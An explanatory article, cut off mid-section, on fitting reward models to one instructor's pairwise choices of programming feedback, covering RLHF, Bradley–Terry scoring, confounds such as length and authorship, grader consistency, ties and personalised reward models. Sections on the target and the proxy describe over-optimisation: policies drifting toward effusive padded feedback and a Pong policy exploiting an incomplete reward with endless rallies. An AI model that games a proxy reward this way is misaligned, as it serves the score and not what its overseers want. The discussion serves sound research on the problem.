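# Reward models trained on one grader's preferences, and the risk of optimising too hard against them

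## Teaching a language model to give feedback like one instructor

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write comments on student work. These comments tend to sound generic, while an instructor usually has a recognisable style, such as opening with praise, going straight to the mistake, or always asking for one more test. To teach a model the style of one instructor, the *grader*, developers can show her pairs of comments on the same piece of work and record which one she prefers. A second model, the *reward model*, learns from these choices to score any comment. Developers then train the language model further to write comments that score highly.

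The general technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developed around groups of hired raters. When one grader replaces them, the reward model's score is only an estimate of that person's judgement, based on a limited set of choices. A language model trained hard enough against that score can end up writing comments that score well but that the grader would never send.

### Grade, diagnosis and voice

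An instructor's feedback on a program includes a grade, a diagnosis and a *voice*. The grade is a mark on a scale. The diagnosis is a claim about what, if anything, is wrong with the program. The voice is how the instructor expresses the feedback, including its tone, order, length, strictness and emphasis. A few test runs will often settle whether a diagnosis is true, but only the instructor can tell whether a message sounds like something she would write.

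*Improving Generative AI Student Feedback* (Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech, 2025) describes a system used in a large university probability course. The system suggested feedback text to the teaching assistants but did not change the grade. It also separated noticing an error from responding to it, a distinction taken from education research. A rubric, automated tests or a separate language model can find the errors, and the model trained on the course's preferences then writes the response. *PERSA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with one professor's style of programming feedback, likewise treats a correct diagnosis and the professor's tone, structure, politeness and specificity as separate requirements.

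Teaching style is sometimes hard to separate from judgement of the student's work. Whether to spell out the fix is a matter of style, but if the fix is wrong, the fault is in the diagnosis. Strictness can show up in the wording or in the mark, and many instructors write sternly but grade generously.

Take an invented case. The input gives a number n and then the numbers from 1 to n in some order, and the program should print how many places apart 1 and n stand. A student hands in this:

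```python
n = int(input())
first = a.index(1)
last = a.index(n)
a = list(map(int, input().split()))
print(abs(first - last))
```

The second line searches a list that does not exist until the fourth, so Python stops with an error. Message P, the plain one, names the error and leaves it there:

> Your program searches the list before it has read the list in.

Message V is in the grader's voice. It adds one encouraging sentence, the fix, and the cases to rerun:

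> Searching for 1 and n separately was a good plan, but your program searches the list before reading it in. Move the line that reads the list above the two searches. Then rerun the program on a sorted list, a reversed list and a list of one number.

Message E exaggerates that voice:

> What a great start! Searching for 1 and n separately was a good plan. You should be proud of how tidy your code is. Your program searches the list before it has read the list in. Move the line that reads the list above the two searches. Then rerun it on a sorted list, a reversed list, a list of one number, a list of two numbers, a list that starts with n, a list that ends with 1, a list with 1 and n side by side, a list of ten numbers, a list of a hundred numbers and a list of a thousand numbers.

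All three contain the same correct diagnosis, word for word. The grader prefers V to P. She has never seen a message like E.

### What imitation leaves out

The obvious way to teach a model to write feedback like one grader is to train it to reproduce feedback the grader has already written. This is called *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). The model receives the student's program and the start of the grader's comment, then predicts the next word or piece of a word. Training raises the probability of the one the grader wrote.

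*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives several reasons why imitation falls short of what people want from a text. The training objective rewards matching the grader's wording, without distinguishing important errors from trivial ones. If she wrote that the student's program searches the list "before" reading it in, a model that writes "after" makes the comment false, whereas writing "run" for "rerun" does no harm. Imitation also pulls the model towards all of her comments, including the ones she rushed. And during training the model always continues text by the grader, whereas in use it continues its own, so an early mistake can lead it into text unlike anything in the training examples.

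A file of old comments also lacks any record of what the grader would have rejected, which matters more for voice than for summaries. A model could not tell from V alone whether she always writes a single encouraging sentence or just happened to write one that afternoon. Ranjan and colleagues suspect that imitation picks up the overall structure of a professor's feedback but may miss finer preferences such as strictness, encouragement and the emphasis on edge cases (unusual inputs, like the list of one number). In the study by Woodrow and colleagues, course staff who judged feedback blind found the imitation-trained model's comments specific to the problem, but noted that they often mirrored the solution in its prompt when an alternative approach would have helped.

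In the summarisation work, people preferred the output of a model trained on comparisons to the human-written reference summary 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained by imitation alone. The comparison-trained models wrote longer summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues attributed about a third of the gap at their larger model size to length. The rest is still a sizeable gain, though the hired raters were judging how faithfully a summary conveyed a post, which is a more widely shared standard than one instructor's taste.

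### Why the grader compares instead of scoring

Choosing between two messages is less affected by shifts in the grader's standards than rating each message from 1 to 10, though a rating can carry more information because it has ten possible values instead of two. Her 7 may mean something different in December than in September, or after she has marked sixty scripts in one evening. A reward model trained on the raw ratings would treat that shift as a difference between messages. When she chooses between two messages on the same program in the same minute, most of the shift cancels out.

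Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested the idea in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, with 100 people in each. Some people entered numbers, and others saw the same items in pairs and picked the larger. The researchers converted the numbers into choices so that they could count errors the same way for both groups. Direct choices had the lower error rate in all seven experiments and took less time. For distances between cities, choices had an error rate of 17% and took a median of 84 seconds, compared with 46% and 305 seconds for numbers.

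The task closest to judging feedback was rating product taglines on originality, clarity and relevance, and there the advantage in error rate nearly disappeared (29% against 31%). Taglines have no right answer, so "error" here means disagreement between different people, which is weak evidence about how consistent one grader would be. The time saving remained, at 251 seconds against 342.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) chose comparisons over scores mainly because they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons. When they tested both for training, predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting scores in simulated robotics, but neither was consistently better on Atari games.

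A comparison gives only one bit of information. If the grader chooses V over P, we don't learn whether she found P unusable or merely a little dry. Shah and colleagues conclude that comparing beats scoring only when the noise in the comparisons is low enough, and they advise trying both on a few items with known answers. Voice has no known answers, so the case for comparisons here rests mostly on the calibration argument, which I think is strong for a grader who will judge messages over a whole term.

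### From comparisons to a trained model

The method began with behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. They had no way to steer it through a backflip and no formula for a good one, so a person watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better clip in each pair. One network learned a reward that predicted these choices, and another learned to move the robot in ways that earned it. After about 900 choices, made in under an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat.

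Stiennon's group extended the approach to summaries, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to a wide range of requests. They produced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, and their method became standard. It works as follows when applied to a grader.

Developers first fine-tune a language model on feedback the grader wrote. The fine-tuned model is called a *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over the messages it might write about a given program. Developers also freeze a copy, the *reference policy*, so they can measure how far the policy later moves from it.

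The next step is to collect comparisons. The policy writes two or more messages about the same student's work, and the grader says which she prefers. Ouyang's team had raters rank between four and nine outputs at a time, which yields many pairs per sitting. Woodrow's team collected pairs during ordinary marking. A teaching assistant saw two drafts and could send one, edit one or write her own, and the team treated an edited or new message as preferred to both drafts.

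The reward model takes the student's program and a message and outputs one number. Training on these pairs of messages adjusts the model to give the preferred message in each pair the higher number. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that converts the gap between the two numbers into the probability that one message is preferred over the other.

In the last stage, policy optimisation, the policy writes messages about new programs and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO in InstructGPT) then makes high-scoring messages more likely. A penalty on the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference policy's, keeps the policy near its starting point. Developers can then collect new comparisons on the improved policy and repeat the process. Woodrow's team used a later method, direct preference optimisation, which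 trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model.

The last stage needs no human judgements. Ouyang and colleagues ran it on about 31,000 prompts without human labels. This makes the method practical, since a grader could never read every message the policy tries out, but it also means that she is absent for most of the learning.

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Its developers noted that they had aligned it to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly about 40 contractors and the researchers themselves. The contractors' preferences had a good deal in common. Reward models trained on some of the contractors predicted the others' choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the contractors they were trained on. That overlap helps in building a general assistant, but a model of one grader has to capture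 whatever sets her apart from other instructors, which a pooled reward model can do without.

### The target and the proxy

The *target* is what the grader would approve on reflection. Nobody can compute it, so training uses the reward model's score, the *proxy reward*, instead. The two can differ even when all of the grader's comparisons are sound.

Christiano and colleagues saw this in the video game Pong. In one test they collected comparisons only at the start of training, and took them from the game's true score instead of from people, which ruled out human error. The reward model captured only part of what mattered. In some runs the policy learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it kept up very long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The early comparisons had not covered the kind of play the policy later reached, and the researchers concluded that human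 feedback should continue during training.

Economists and social scientists knew this pattern long before. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone tries to use them for control. Goodhart's law is now usually quoted in the wording of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, from a 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (The "target" here is the proxy.) The psychologist Donald Campbell made the same complaint about schools in 1976, writing that achievement tests may be good indicators under normal teaching but lose that value once the scores become the goal.

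The grader would see the problem in messages like E. Her choice of V over P fits the idea that one encouraging sentence and a few well-chosen tests are right, but it fits equally well with the idea that more of both is always better. A reward model that has learned the second idea will score E above V, and policy optimisation will move the policy towards E. *Over-optimisation* is training past the point where a rising proxy reward still improves the target, and *drift* is the resulting movement of the feedback away from what the grader wants. A comparison between E and V would expose the mistake, but the policy was not yet writing anything like E when the grader made her choices.

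## What a grader's comparisons contain besides the grader's voice

When the grader chooses V over P, the record contains her choice but not her reason. V has an encouraging sentence, which is part of her voice, but it is also four times as long as P (48 words to 12), and only V gives a fix. If she typed V herself and a language model wrote P, they also differ in authorship. A reward model could use any of these differences to score V higher. Differences that accompany her voice and could explain her choices equally well are called *confounds*.

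### Where the pairs come from

The easiest pairs to collect come from the grader's old comments. Developers take a comment she once wrote, have a language model comment on the same program, and record hers as the winner without asking her to compare the two. A human then wrote every winner and a machine wrote every loser, so a reward model can get nearly every pair right by detecting authorship, for example from a missing capital letter or a mention of Tuesday's lecture. Detecting authorship doesn't help in the next stage of training, where the policy writes all the comments. The reward model's score then no longer separates good comments from bad ones, and the policy may also learn to drop capital letters to raise its score.

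In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) used other people's writing for the losing texts in their comparisons, after finding that simple classifiers could spot the traces of machine writing. General-purpose reward models have a milder form of this problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores of five such models depended on how typical a response was of one language model's writing compared with that of others. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for particular language models. Authorship should affect a reward model's scores far more when it predicts the winner of every pair.

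The grader's own comments are also more often correct than the machine's. Ranjan and colleagues, for instance, describe their preferred messages as matching the instructor's style "and typically correctness". A reward model trained on such pairs may reward both style and correctness without learning which matters more to the grader. It could then score a message in her voice with a wrong diagnosis above a plain message with the right one.

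When a grader chooses between two drafts from the same language model, authorship can't explain her choice. The drafts still differ in length, correctness and tone, and she can only choose among differences that the model happens to produce. If neither draft contains a well-placed compliment, her choice can't show that she likes one. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare chatbots, warns that users may also favour the answer that arrives sooner, and that the opening of an answer can have too much influence. Developers can deal with speed by showing both drafts at once, and they can shuffle the order to deal with any habit of picking the left-hand draft. The influence of openings is harder to remove, because opening with praise may be part of the grader's voice.

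A third source is the grader's edits, where the edited message wins over the original draft. The two differ only where she changed something, which makes an edit the most precise of these comparisons. If she deletes a second compliment and leaves the rest alone, there is little doubt that she disliked that compliment. But she also edits to correct wrong diagnoses, and the record doesn't separate those corrections from changes of style. If her edits usually add a test case, the longer message will usually win. She may also stop once a message is good enough to send, so she might have written the parts she left alone differently. When the teaching assistants in Woodrow's study wrote their own messages instead of editing a draft, authorship became a confound again.

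Developers can also create the loser deliberately, for example by having a machine rewrite V without its encouragement, but then only the loser has been rewritten by a machine. Rewriting both sides avoids this. Alternatively, the loser can be another instructor's comment on the same program. Both authors are then human, and much of the difference is in their voices, although they may also disagree about the diagnosis. Such pairs show how the grader differs from that colleague, which may not be what she would object to in a machine's draft. If the colleague was commenting on a different program, the reward model can find the winner just by checking which comment fits the code.

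### One set of choices, several explanations

Suppose the grader has forty recorded choices, all like V against P. Every time, the winner is longer, she typed it, and it has one encouraging sentence and a fix that works. The table shows which message should win under each of four simple explanations of her choices, for that kind of pair and for four other kinds.

| Left message | Right message | Encouragement decides | Length decides | Authorship decides | A working fix decides |
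|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V, typed by the grader | P, written by a model | left | left | left | left |
| A model's message with one encouraging sentence | The same message with a neutral sentence of equal length | left | tie | tie | tie |
| A model's message with padding | The same message without padding | tie | left | tie | tie |
| V, typed by the grader | A model's paraphrase of V, equally long | tie | tie | left | tie |
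| A model's message with a working fix | The same message with a fix that fails | tie | tie | tie | left |

All forty choices are of the first kind, so they can't separate the four explanations, and more choices of that kind wouldn't help. Each of the other rows isolates one explanation. For the second row, developers could replace "Searching for 1 and n separately was a good plan" with "Your program searches for 1 and for n separately" and leave the rest of the message unchanged. Ten such pairs are enough to detect a strong preference. If encouragement made no difference and she chose at random, she would pick the same type of message in nine or more of the ten pairs only about 2% of the time.

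More than one explanation can be true. If a grader cares about both voice and correctness, developers need to learn how she trades one against the other, which takes a pair in which the two conflict. An example is P against a version of V that wrongly tells the student to move the two searches below the print line, which would make the program print two values before computing them. If she picks P, she puts correctness ahead of voice, at least for an error that bad. These pairs test only whether a feature matters, so developers also need pairs like E against V to learn how much of it she wants.

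The data may already contain some conflicting pairs. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test set from a large public collection of human choices. It keeps the pairs in which people preferred the shorter response even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that relies on length will get those pairs wrong. Developers could search the grader's existing choices in the same way before asking her for new ones, though a set as uniform as these forty would contain no such pairs.

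### How reward models respond to length, formatting and tone

Singhal and colleagues drew attention to the link between length and reward in 2023, and later work has found it in human choices as well as in reward models. In the preference data analysed in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the chosen responses were slightly longer and slightly more positive in tone than the rejected ones, but polite phrases were about equally common in both. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) looked at answers to clinical cases and found that the preferred answers were also longer and tended to do worse on safety-critical criteria.

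Reward models can turn small tendencies like these into larger ones. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to bring the feature back to normal, so both answers in each pair were machine rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models and three language models acting as judges.

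On average, the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. The reward models disagreed with it more than 50% of the time on jargon and vagueness. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, when only one answer had jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. This slight preference may have been enough for the reward models to treat jargon as a sign of quality. Across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

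With lists, by contrast, the reward models were mostly reproducing a preference that the human judges shared. People had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had one, and the reward models disagreed with the human judges on only about 15% of the list pairs. Favouring lists would still be a mistake in a reward model for a grader who writes in plain sentences. Bold text raises the same problem, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) includes it among the style features that reward models can favour.

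A reward model can also be biased against long answers. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models could pick a correct answer to a school maths question over an incorrect one, which averaged 184 words. The correct answer was first concise (171 words on average) and then padded (477 words). An older reward model did no better than chance with the concise answers but often picked the padded ones. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, did worse when the correct answer was padded, so correcting for length can evidently go too far.

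The accuracy of the same five models fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty. On questions they could otherwise answer correctly, they also favoured a wrong answer suggested by the user between 24% and 63% of the time. Both biases matter for feedback on programs, because many instructors hedge on purpose ("I think the problem may be in your loop") so that students check for themselves, and students leave comments in their code claiming that a broken line works. A general-purpose reward model could keep these biases when developers train it further on the grader's choices, and a few hundred choices may not remove them.

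Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, measured the effect of tone more directly. They had a language model label conversations from a public dataset for 19 features. The dataset was meant to teach two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17, which they called "spoiler" features, included eloquence and positive sentiment. They then estimated how many points each feature added to a reward model's score with the others held constant. On a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2, eloquence added 1.40 points before the model was trained on the dataset and still added 0.81 afterwards.

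Next they had a language model reword a random 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71% of pairs. Of the five features they checked, only shifts in positive sentiment had a statistically significant effect. When the preferred text became less positive, the odds that the reward model switched to favouring the rejected text rose by 13%. The effect is modest, and it comes from a small reward model built on an older design. But encouragement is part of many teachers' voices, and pairs like V against P don't give a reward model enough information to separate a preference for the grader's kind of encouragement from a preference for a cheerful tone.

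A preference for longer responses is not always a bias. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that people often want more detail, which takes more words, and that the true correlation between length and preference may not be zero. According to work cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), the score from a reward model with no length correction rises little beyond roughly 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), which fits the idea that early words carry more information than later ones. Feedback like V is short enough that extra words still raise its score. V's additional words contain the fix and the test cases, and a correction that removed the effect of length on the score might also remove some of the credit for those.

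### The grader as a measuring instrument

A reward model sometimes disagrees with a recorded choice because the person chose badly. In the data that Revel and colleagues studied, the reward model still scored the rejected text higher in 26% of pairs after training. The language model that had labelled the features agreed with the human choice in only 34% of the pairs that the reward model got wrong both before and after training, compared with 86% of those it got right both times. The two models may share a preference that people don't, but the researchers found many pairs nearly impossible to tell apart, which suggests some of the human choices were close to guesses.

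Showing a grader some of the same pairs again a few weeks later, with left and right swapped, directly measures how consistent she is. If she slips on a fraction *e* of her choices, independently each time, her two answers to the same pair match with probability (1 − *e*)² + *e*². If they match on 82% of pairs, she slips about 10% of the time, and even a perfect model of her taste would agree with only 90% of her recorded choices. If they match on 68%, she slips about 20% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. With fifty repeated pairs, a measured match rate of 82% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. Slips tend to occur on close pairs, where she has little preference and a wrong label does the least harm.

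The raters who compared outputs for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. That figure measures how much taste they shared, not how consistent each rater was. A grader could match her own earlier choices every time and still disagree with half her colleagues. Averaging her choices with theirs would remove that disagreement, but it would also remove much of her voice.

A grader may judge the same material differently on different occasions. In 1930 the American education researcher Walter Crosby Eells had teachers mark the same written answers twice, eleven weeks apart, and concluded that one teacher's marks varied about as much as marks from different teachers. Choices between two messages should be more consistent than marks, but there is little evidence on how much more. Gavin Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed annotation studies in language technology in 2023 and found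 that researchers rarely report how well annotators agree with themselves.

Repeated pairs can also show why she was inconsistent. If she was tired, mismatches should be more common among choices made late in a long session. If her standards have changed, her new choices should mostly favour the same kind of message. Suppose she reverses ten choices out of fifty, nine of them in favour of the message with less praise. That looks like a change of mind, and adding more old choices to the data would only preserve a standard she has given up. Since the target is what she would approve on reflection, the sensible next step is to show her the ten pairs and ask which choice she stands by.

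### What comparative judgement adds

Schools and exam boards have for years assessed students' work through pairwise choices, a method called *comparative judgement*. The idea goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who described in 1927 how to place items on a scale using only comparisons between them. Typically, several judges see pairs of essays and pick the better one in each pair. A statistical model, often the same Bradley–Terry model that reward models use, then places each essay on a scale.

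Researchers usually report how well this works as a reliability between 0 and 1, the share of the variation in the estimated positions that isn't measurement error. San Verhavert and colleagues (2019) pooled 49 such assessments and found that reaching a reliability of 0.70 takes about 10 to 14 comparisons per essay, and 0.90 takes 26 to 37. Each comparison involves two essays, so a set of 100 needs about 500 to 700 comparisons for the lower figure and 1,300 to 1,850 for the higher one. Some systems choose each new pair to match essays that seem close in quality so far. Tom Bramley showed with simulations in 2015 that this inflates the reliability, which can be fairly high even when the judges choose at random.

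These numbers don't apply to training a reward model. Comparative judgement needs many comparisons per essay because it estimates each essay's position separately, without using the text. A reward model reads the text, so what it learns from one message carries over to others, and it is usually better to have the grader compare new pairs than to place a few messages precisely. Comparative judgement is more useful for building a small reference set. With 30 messages, 150 to 210 choices by the grader would produce a ranking to compare with the reward model's scores. This assumes she is about as consistent as a typical panel of judges. A panel's reliability partly reflects how far its members agree, so one person working alone could be more or less reliable.

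### Ties and degrees of preference

In several rows of the table above, the expected answer was a tie. If the grader has to choose anyway, she will pick one side more or less at random, and the reward model will learn from a preference she doesn't have. In the survey by Ranjan and colleagues, instructors comparing two messages chose a tie 14.6% of the time overall and 32.7% on technical correctness.

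*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple way to use ties. A win for the first message counts as 1, a win for the second as 0 and a tie as 0.5, and training moves the reward model's predicted probability that the first message wins towards that number. For a tie, the best fit is to give both messages the same score. The method also allows finer answers, so "slightly better" might count as 0.75. Liu's group suggest telling annotators that this label means 75% of people would prefer the first message. For a single grader, the natural equivalent is that she would choose it three times out of four if she saw the pair afresh.

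In their experiments, allowing ties raised accuracy on a separate benchmark from 76.7% to 80.2% for one reward model and from 82.4% to 85.8% for another. Using five levels instead of three added less than one percentage point for the first model and almost nothing for the second. The methods hardly differed on held-out pairs from the original dataset. A larger reward model generated all of these labels, so the results don't show how well people would use the extra options. Finer levels also bring back a problem that comparisons were meant to avoid, because what the grader means by "slightly better" may change over a term. Three options look like a good compromise for a single grader.

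Ties can't replace choices, though. When Liu's group trained on ties alone, accuracy on the benchmark fell below 50%, because a reward model that gives every message the same score fits the data perfectly. Reward models trained on mixtures with 25% to 75% ties generally did at least as well on held-out pairs as those trained on choices alone, but on the benchmark they sometimes did better and sometimes worse.

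A tie can also correct for a known confound such as length. If the grader calls the padded and unpadded versions of a message equally good, training on that tie teaches the reward model to give the padding no credit. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) chooses the ties that would most reduce a model's reliance on an unwanted feature. Training on ties only works if the grader really is indifferent between the two versions. Developers who label such pairs as ties without asking her are deciding for her that length doesn't matter.

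Recording whether a tie means "both are fine" or "neither will do" also helps, because a tie only teaches the reward model that the two scores should be equal, not whether they should be high or low. When the grader rejects both drafts, she can write a short message of her own or quickly edit the better draft. Either gives the reward model a winner to learn from, though such pairs have their own confounds.

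## Fitting a reward model to one person's comparisons

### From choices to scores

Most reward models turn choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(V) and r(P) are the scores of messages V and P, the model gives the probability that the grader picks V as

σ(r(V) − r(P)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The sigmoid function σ converts a gap of 0 to a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 to 73% and a gap of 3 to 95%. Equivalently, the odds that V beats P are e (about 2.72) raised to the power of the gap.

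Suppose the grader picks V over P three times in four, over many pairs like this one. The odds are 3 to 1, so the gap must be the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10.

Training finds this gap by minimising the *log loss*. For each comparison the loss is −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), which is small if the reward model gave the grader's choice a high probability. With a gap of 1.10, the loss is 0.29 each time V wins and 1.39 each time P wins, an average of 0.56. With no gap, it is 0.69 every time. With a gap of 3, the average rises to 0.80, because the model gives P such a low probability that the loss is 3.05 each time P wins.

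If she picks V every time, as in the forty choices of the previous section, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no gap is best. The size of the gap then depends on how long developers train and on any penalty they put on large scores, and they can infer almost nothing from it about how strongly she prefers V.

The score comes from a modified language model. An ordinary language model converts a text into a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, then uses a final layer to turn that list into a probability for each possible next token. Developers replace the final layer with a *scalar head*, which multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds up the results to get the score. They usually train the rest of the network along with the head, so the list changes to hold information that helps predict the grader's choices.

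### What comparisons leave undetermined

The formula uses only the difference between two messages' scores. Adding 5 to the score of every message about one program therefore changes none of the predictions. The added number can differ from program to program, because the grader never compares messages about different students' programs. If a message about one program scores 2 and a message about another scores 1, she wouldn't necessarily be happier with the first. Developers who wanted to send every message above some score automatically would need other evidence to set the threshold, such as a record of which messages she was willing to send.

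Comparisons don't set a zero point for a reward model's scores, so Ouyang's team had to choose one for InstructGPT. They shifted the scores so that the texts their raters had written averaged zero. The lack of a fixed zero does little harm in policy optimisation, because the aim is to find the highest-scoring messages about a given program.

The scale of the scores is also ambiguous. A gap of 1.10 could come from a grader who mildly prefers V, or from one who always prefers V on reflection but clicks the wrong button a quarter of the time. A more careful grader with the same taste would produce larger gaps. This matters when developers weigh the score against something else, such as the KL penalty, because the same penalty restrains the policy less when the grader is more careful.

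Because the model gives each message a single number, it also can't represent circular preferences. If V beats P at odds of 3 to 1, and P beats a third message Q at 3 to 1, the model has to predict that V beats Q at 9 to 1, regardless of which one the grader would choose.

The most serious gap in the data is the messages that the grader has never compared. P has no encouraging sentences, V has one and E has three. If a reward model fits V's advantage as the effect of its encouraging sentence, each such sentence adds 1.10 points, so P scores 0, V scores 1.10 and E scores 3.30. The difference between E and V is 2.20, or twice ln 3, which corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. The model therefore predicts that the grader would choose E over V nine times in ten, although she has never compared them.

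Other explanations of the same choices lead to other predictions. In this table, P always scores 0, and the figures in brackets are the amounts in P, V and E.

| What earns the points | Score of V | Score of E | Predicted chance that E beats V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each encouraging sentence (0, 1, 3) | 1.10 | 3.30 | 90% |
| Each test case (0, 3, 10) | 1.10 | 3.66 | 93% |
| Each word (12, 48, 106) | 1.10 | 2.87 | 85% |
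| A working fix (no, yes, yes) | 1.10 | 1.10 | 50% |
| Being close to one encouraging sentence (1 away, 0 away, 2 away) | 1.10 | −1.10 | 10% |

All five rows fit her choices between V and P equally well, and more choices of that kind would only make the estimate of the 1.10 gap more precise. With 30 wins for V in 40 choices, the gap could plausibly be between about 0.4 and 1.8. Across that range, the first row's prediction of how often E beats V would go from 68% to 97%. That is a wide range, but the first and last rows differ by much more.

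One way to settle this is to ask the grader about E and V. Another is to use other people's choices, if some of those people have compared similar messages and the reward model can identify which of them the grader resembles.

### Borrowing from other people's choices

A grader might make a few hundred comparisons in a term, but a reward model has billions of parameters. In experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and few instructors would agree to make that many.

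The simplest way to get more data is to pool the comparisons of many instructors and train one reward model on all of them. This model predicts the average opinion. Suppose half of the instructors pick V over P three times in four, and the other half pick P three times in four. V and P each get 50% of the pooled choices, so the model gives them the same score and its predictions are right only half the time. A model that is also given the instructor's identity can be right 75% of the time.

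Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, prove a general version of this point. Knowing who the person is before choosing a response never lowers the expected number of satisfied people, and raises it when people disagree. They also show that if everyone has the same taste, a model that distinguishes between people gains nothing and will generally need more data to reach the same accuracy.

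Most of a *personalised reward model* is shared by all graders and trained on their pooled comparisons, while a small part is specific to each grader and needs only a few of that grader's own choices. Designs differ mainly in the small part, which may be a set of weights, a vector that a network infers, a written description, or a list of criteria.

### Shared features with personal weights

Barreto's group, at Google DeepMind, compute person h's score for message y about program x as a weighted sum:

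r_h(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_dφ_d(x, y)

Each φ is a *reward feature*, a number that describes some aspect of the message. The features are the same for everyone, but the weights w₁ to w_d are specific to person h and represent how much she likes or dislikes each feature. A network learns the features from the choices, so nobody has to name them in advance.

Training has two stages. Developers first collect comparisons from many raters and label each comparison with its rater's anonymous number. They take a language model, replace its final layer with d scalar heads instead of one, and use the log loss to train the whole network together with a separate set of weights for each rater. This training preserves features that help explain why raters differ.

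When a new grader arrives, developers freeze the features and fit only her weights to her comparisons. This is logistic regression, whose loss has no suboptimal minima where training could get stuck. It can work with little data because, with 32 features, the grader's choices have to determine only 32 numbers instead of billions.

Barreto and colleagues tested the design with artificial raters on about 61,000 pairs of chatbot responses. Every rater liked or disliked each of 13 properties that a program could compute, such as length and the number of adverbs. The reward model wasn't given these properties and had to learn its own features. Given ten comparisons from each of 500 raters who weren't in the training data, it predicted about 70% of their other choices, clearly better than the unpersonalised model. With 30 comparisons per rater and at least 32 features, it did well even when raters'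 tastes varied as much as possible.

These figures are probably optimistic for a real instructor, because the artificial raters never made mistakes and their preferences were exact weighted sums of the kind the method assumes. In a more realistic test, eight or ten existing reward models served as the raters, and the method received 50 comparisons from each new one. It matched or beat the unpersonalised model in most cases, on pairs selected because at least three of the raters disagreed with the majority.

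For comparison, the researchers took an ordinary pooled reward model and refitted only its final layer to each new rater. This did no better than leaving the pooled model unchanged, apparently because a network that was never trained to distinguish between raters tends not to keep the features on which they differ.

The pool also needs enough people. Barreto and colleagues derive a limit on how far a model's average loss in training can be from its average loss over everyone. For m raters who judge n pairs each, the limit shrinks roughly with the square root of

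(W/n + B) / m,

where W measures how much the loss varies between pairs judged by the same person, and B how much its average varies between people. More comparisons per rater reduce the effect of W but not of B. Take W and B both equal to 1 and a budget of 1,000 comparisons. Ten instructors who judge 100 pairs each give 0.101, and a hundred instructors who judge ten pairs each give 0.011, so the second plan cuts the error to about a third. A single course with ten teaching assistants is therefore a weak pool, however many drafts they compare.

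Sharing features doesn't remove the confounds in the grader's own choices. Forty choices like V against P push her 32 weights in a single direction without constraining the others, so the ten to thirty comparisons still need to vary. Barreto and colleagues report that Idan Shenfeld and others, who independently proposed the same design, choose each person's comparisons to be as informative as possible.

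The pool can help with E, though. A feature can be any function of the message, including one that rises until the message has one encouraging sentence and falls as more are added. If some instructors in the pool have compared effusive messages with moderate ones and disagreed about them, the network can reduce its training loss by learning such a feature. Fitting the grader's own weights then takes only a comparison or two that involve it.

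### Placing the grader among prototypes

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes a small number K of typical tastes, or prototypes, and uses weights to describe each person as a mixture of them. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so a grader might be 80% one prototype and 20% another.

In one version of PAL, each prototype is a point in an abstract space, and so is each message. A person's ideal point is the weighted average of the prototypes:

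a = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_Kp_K

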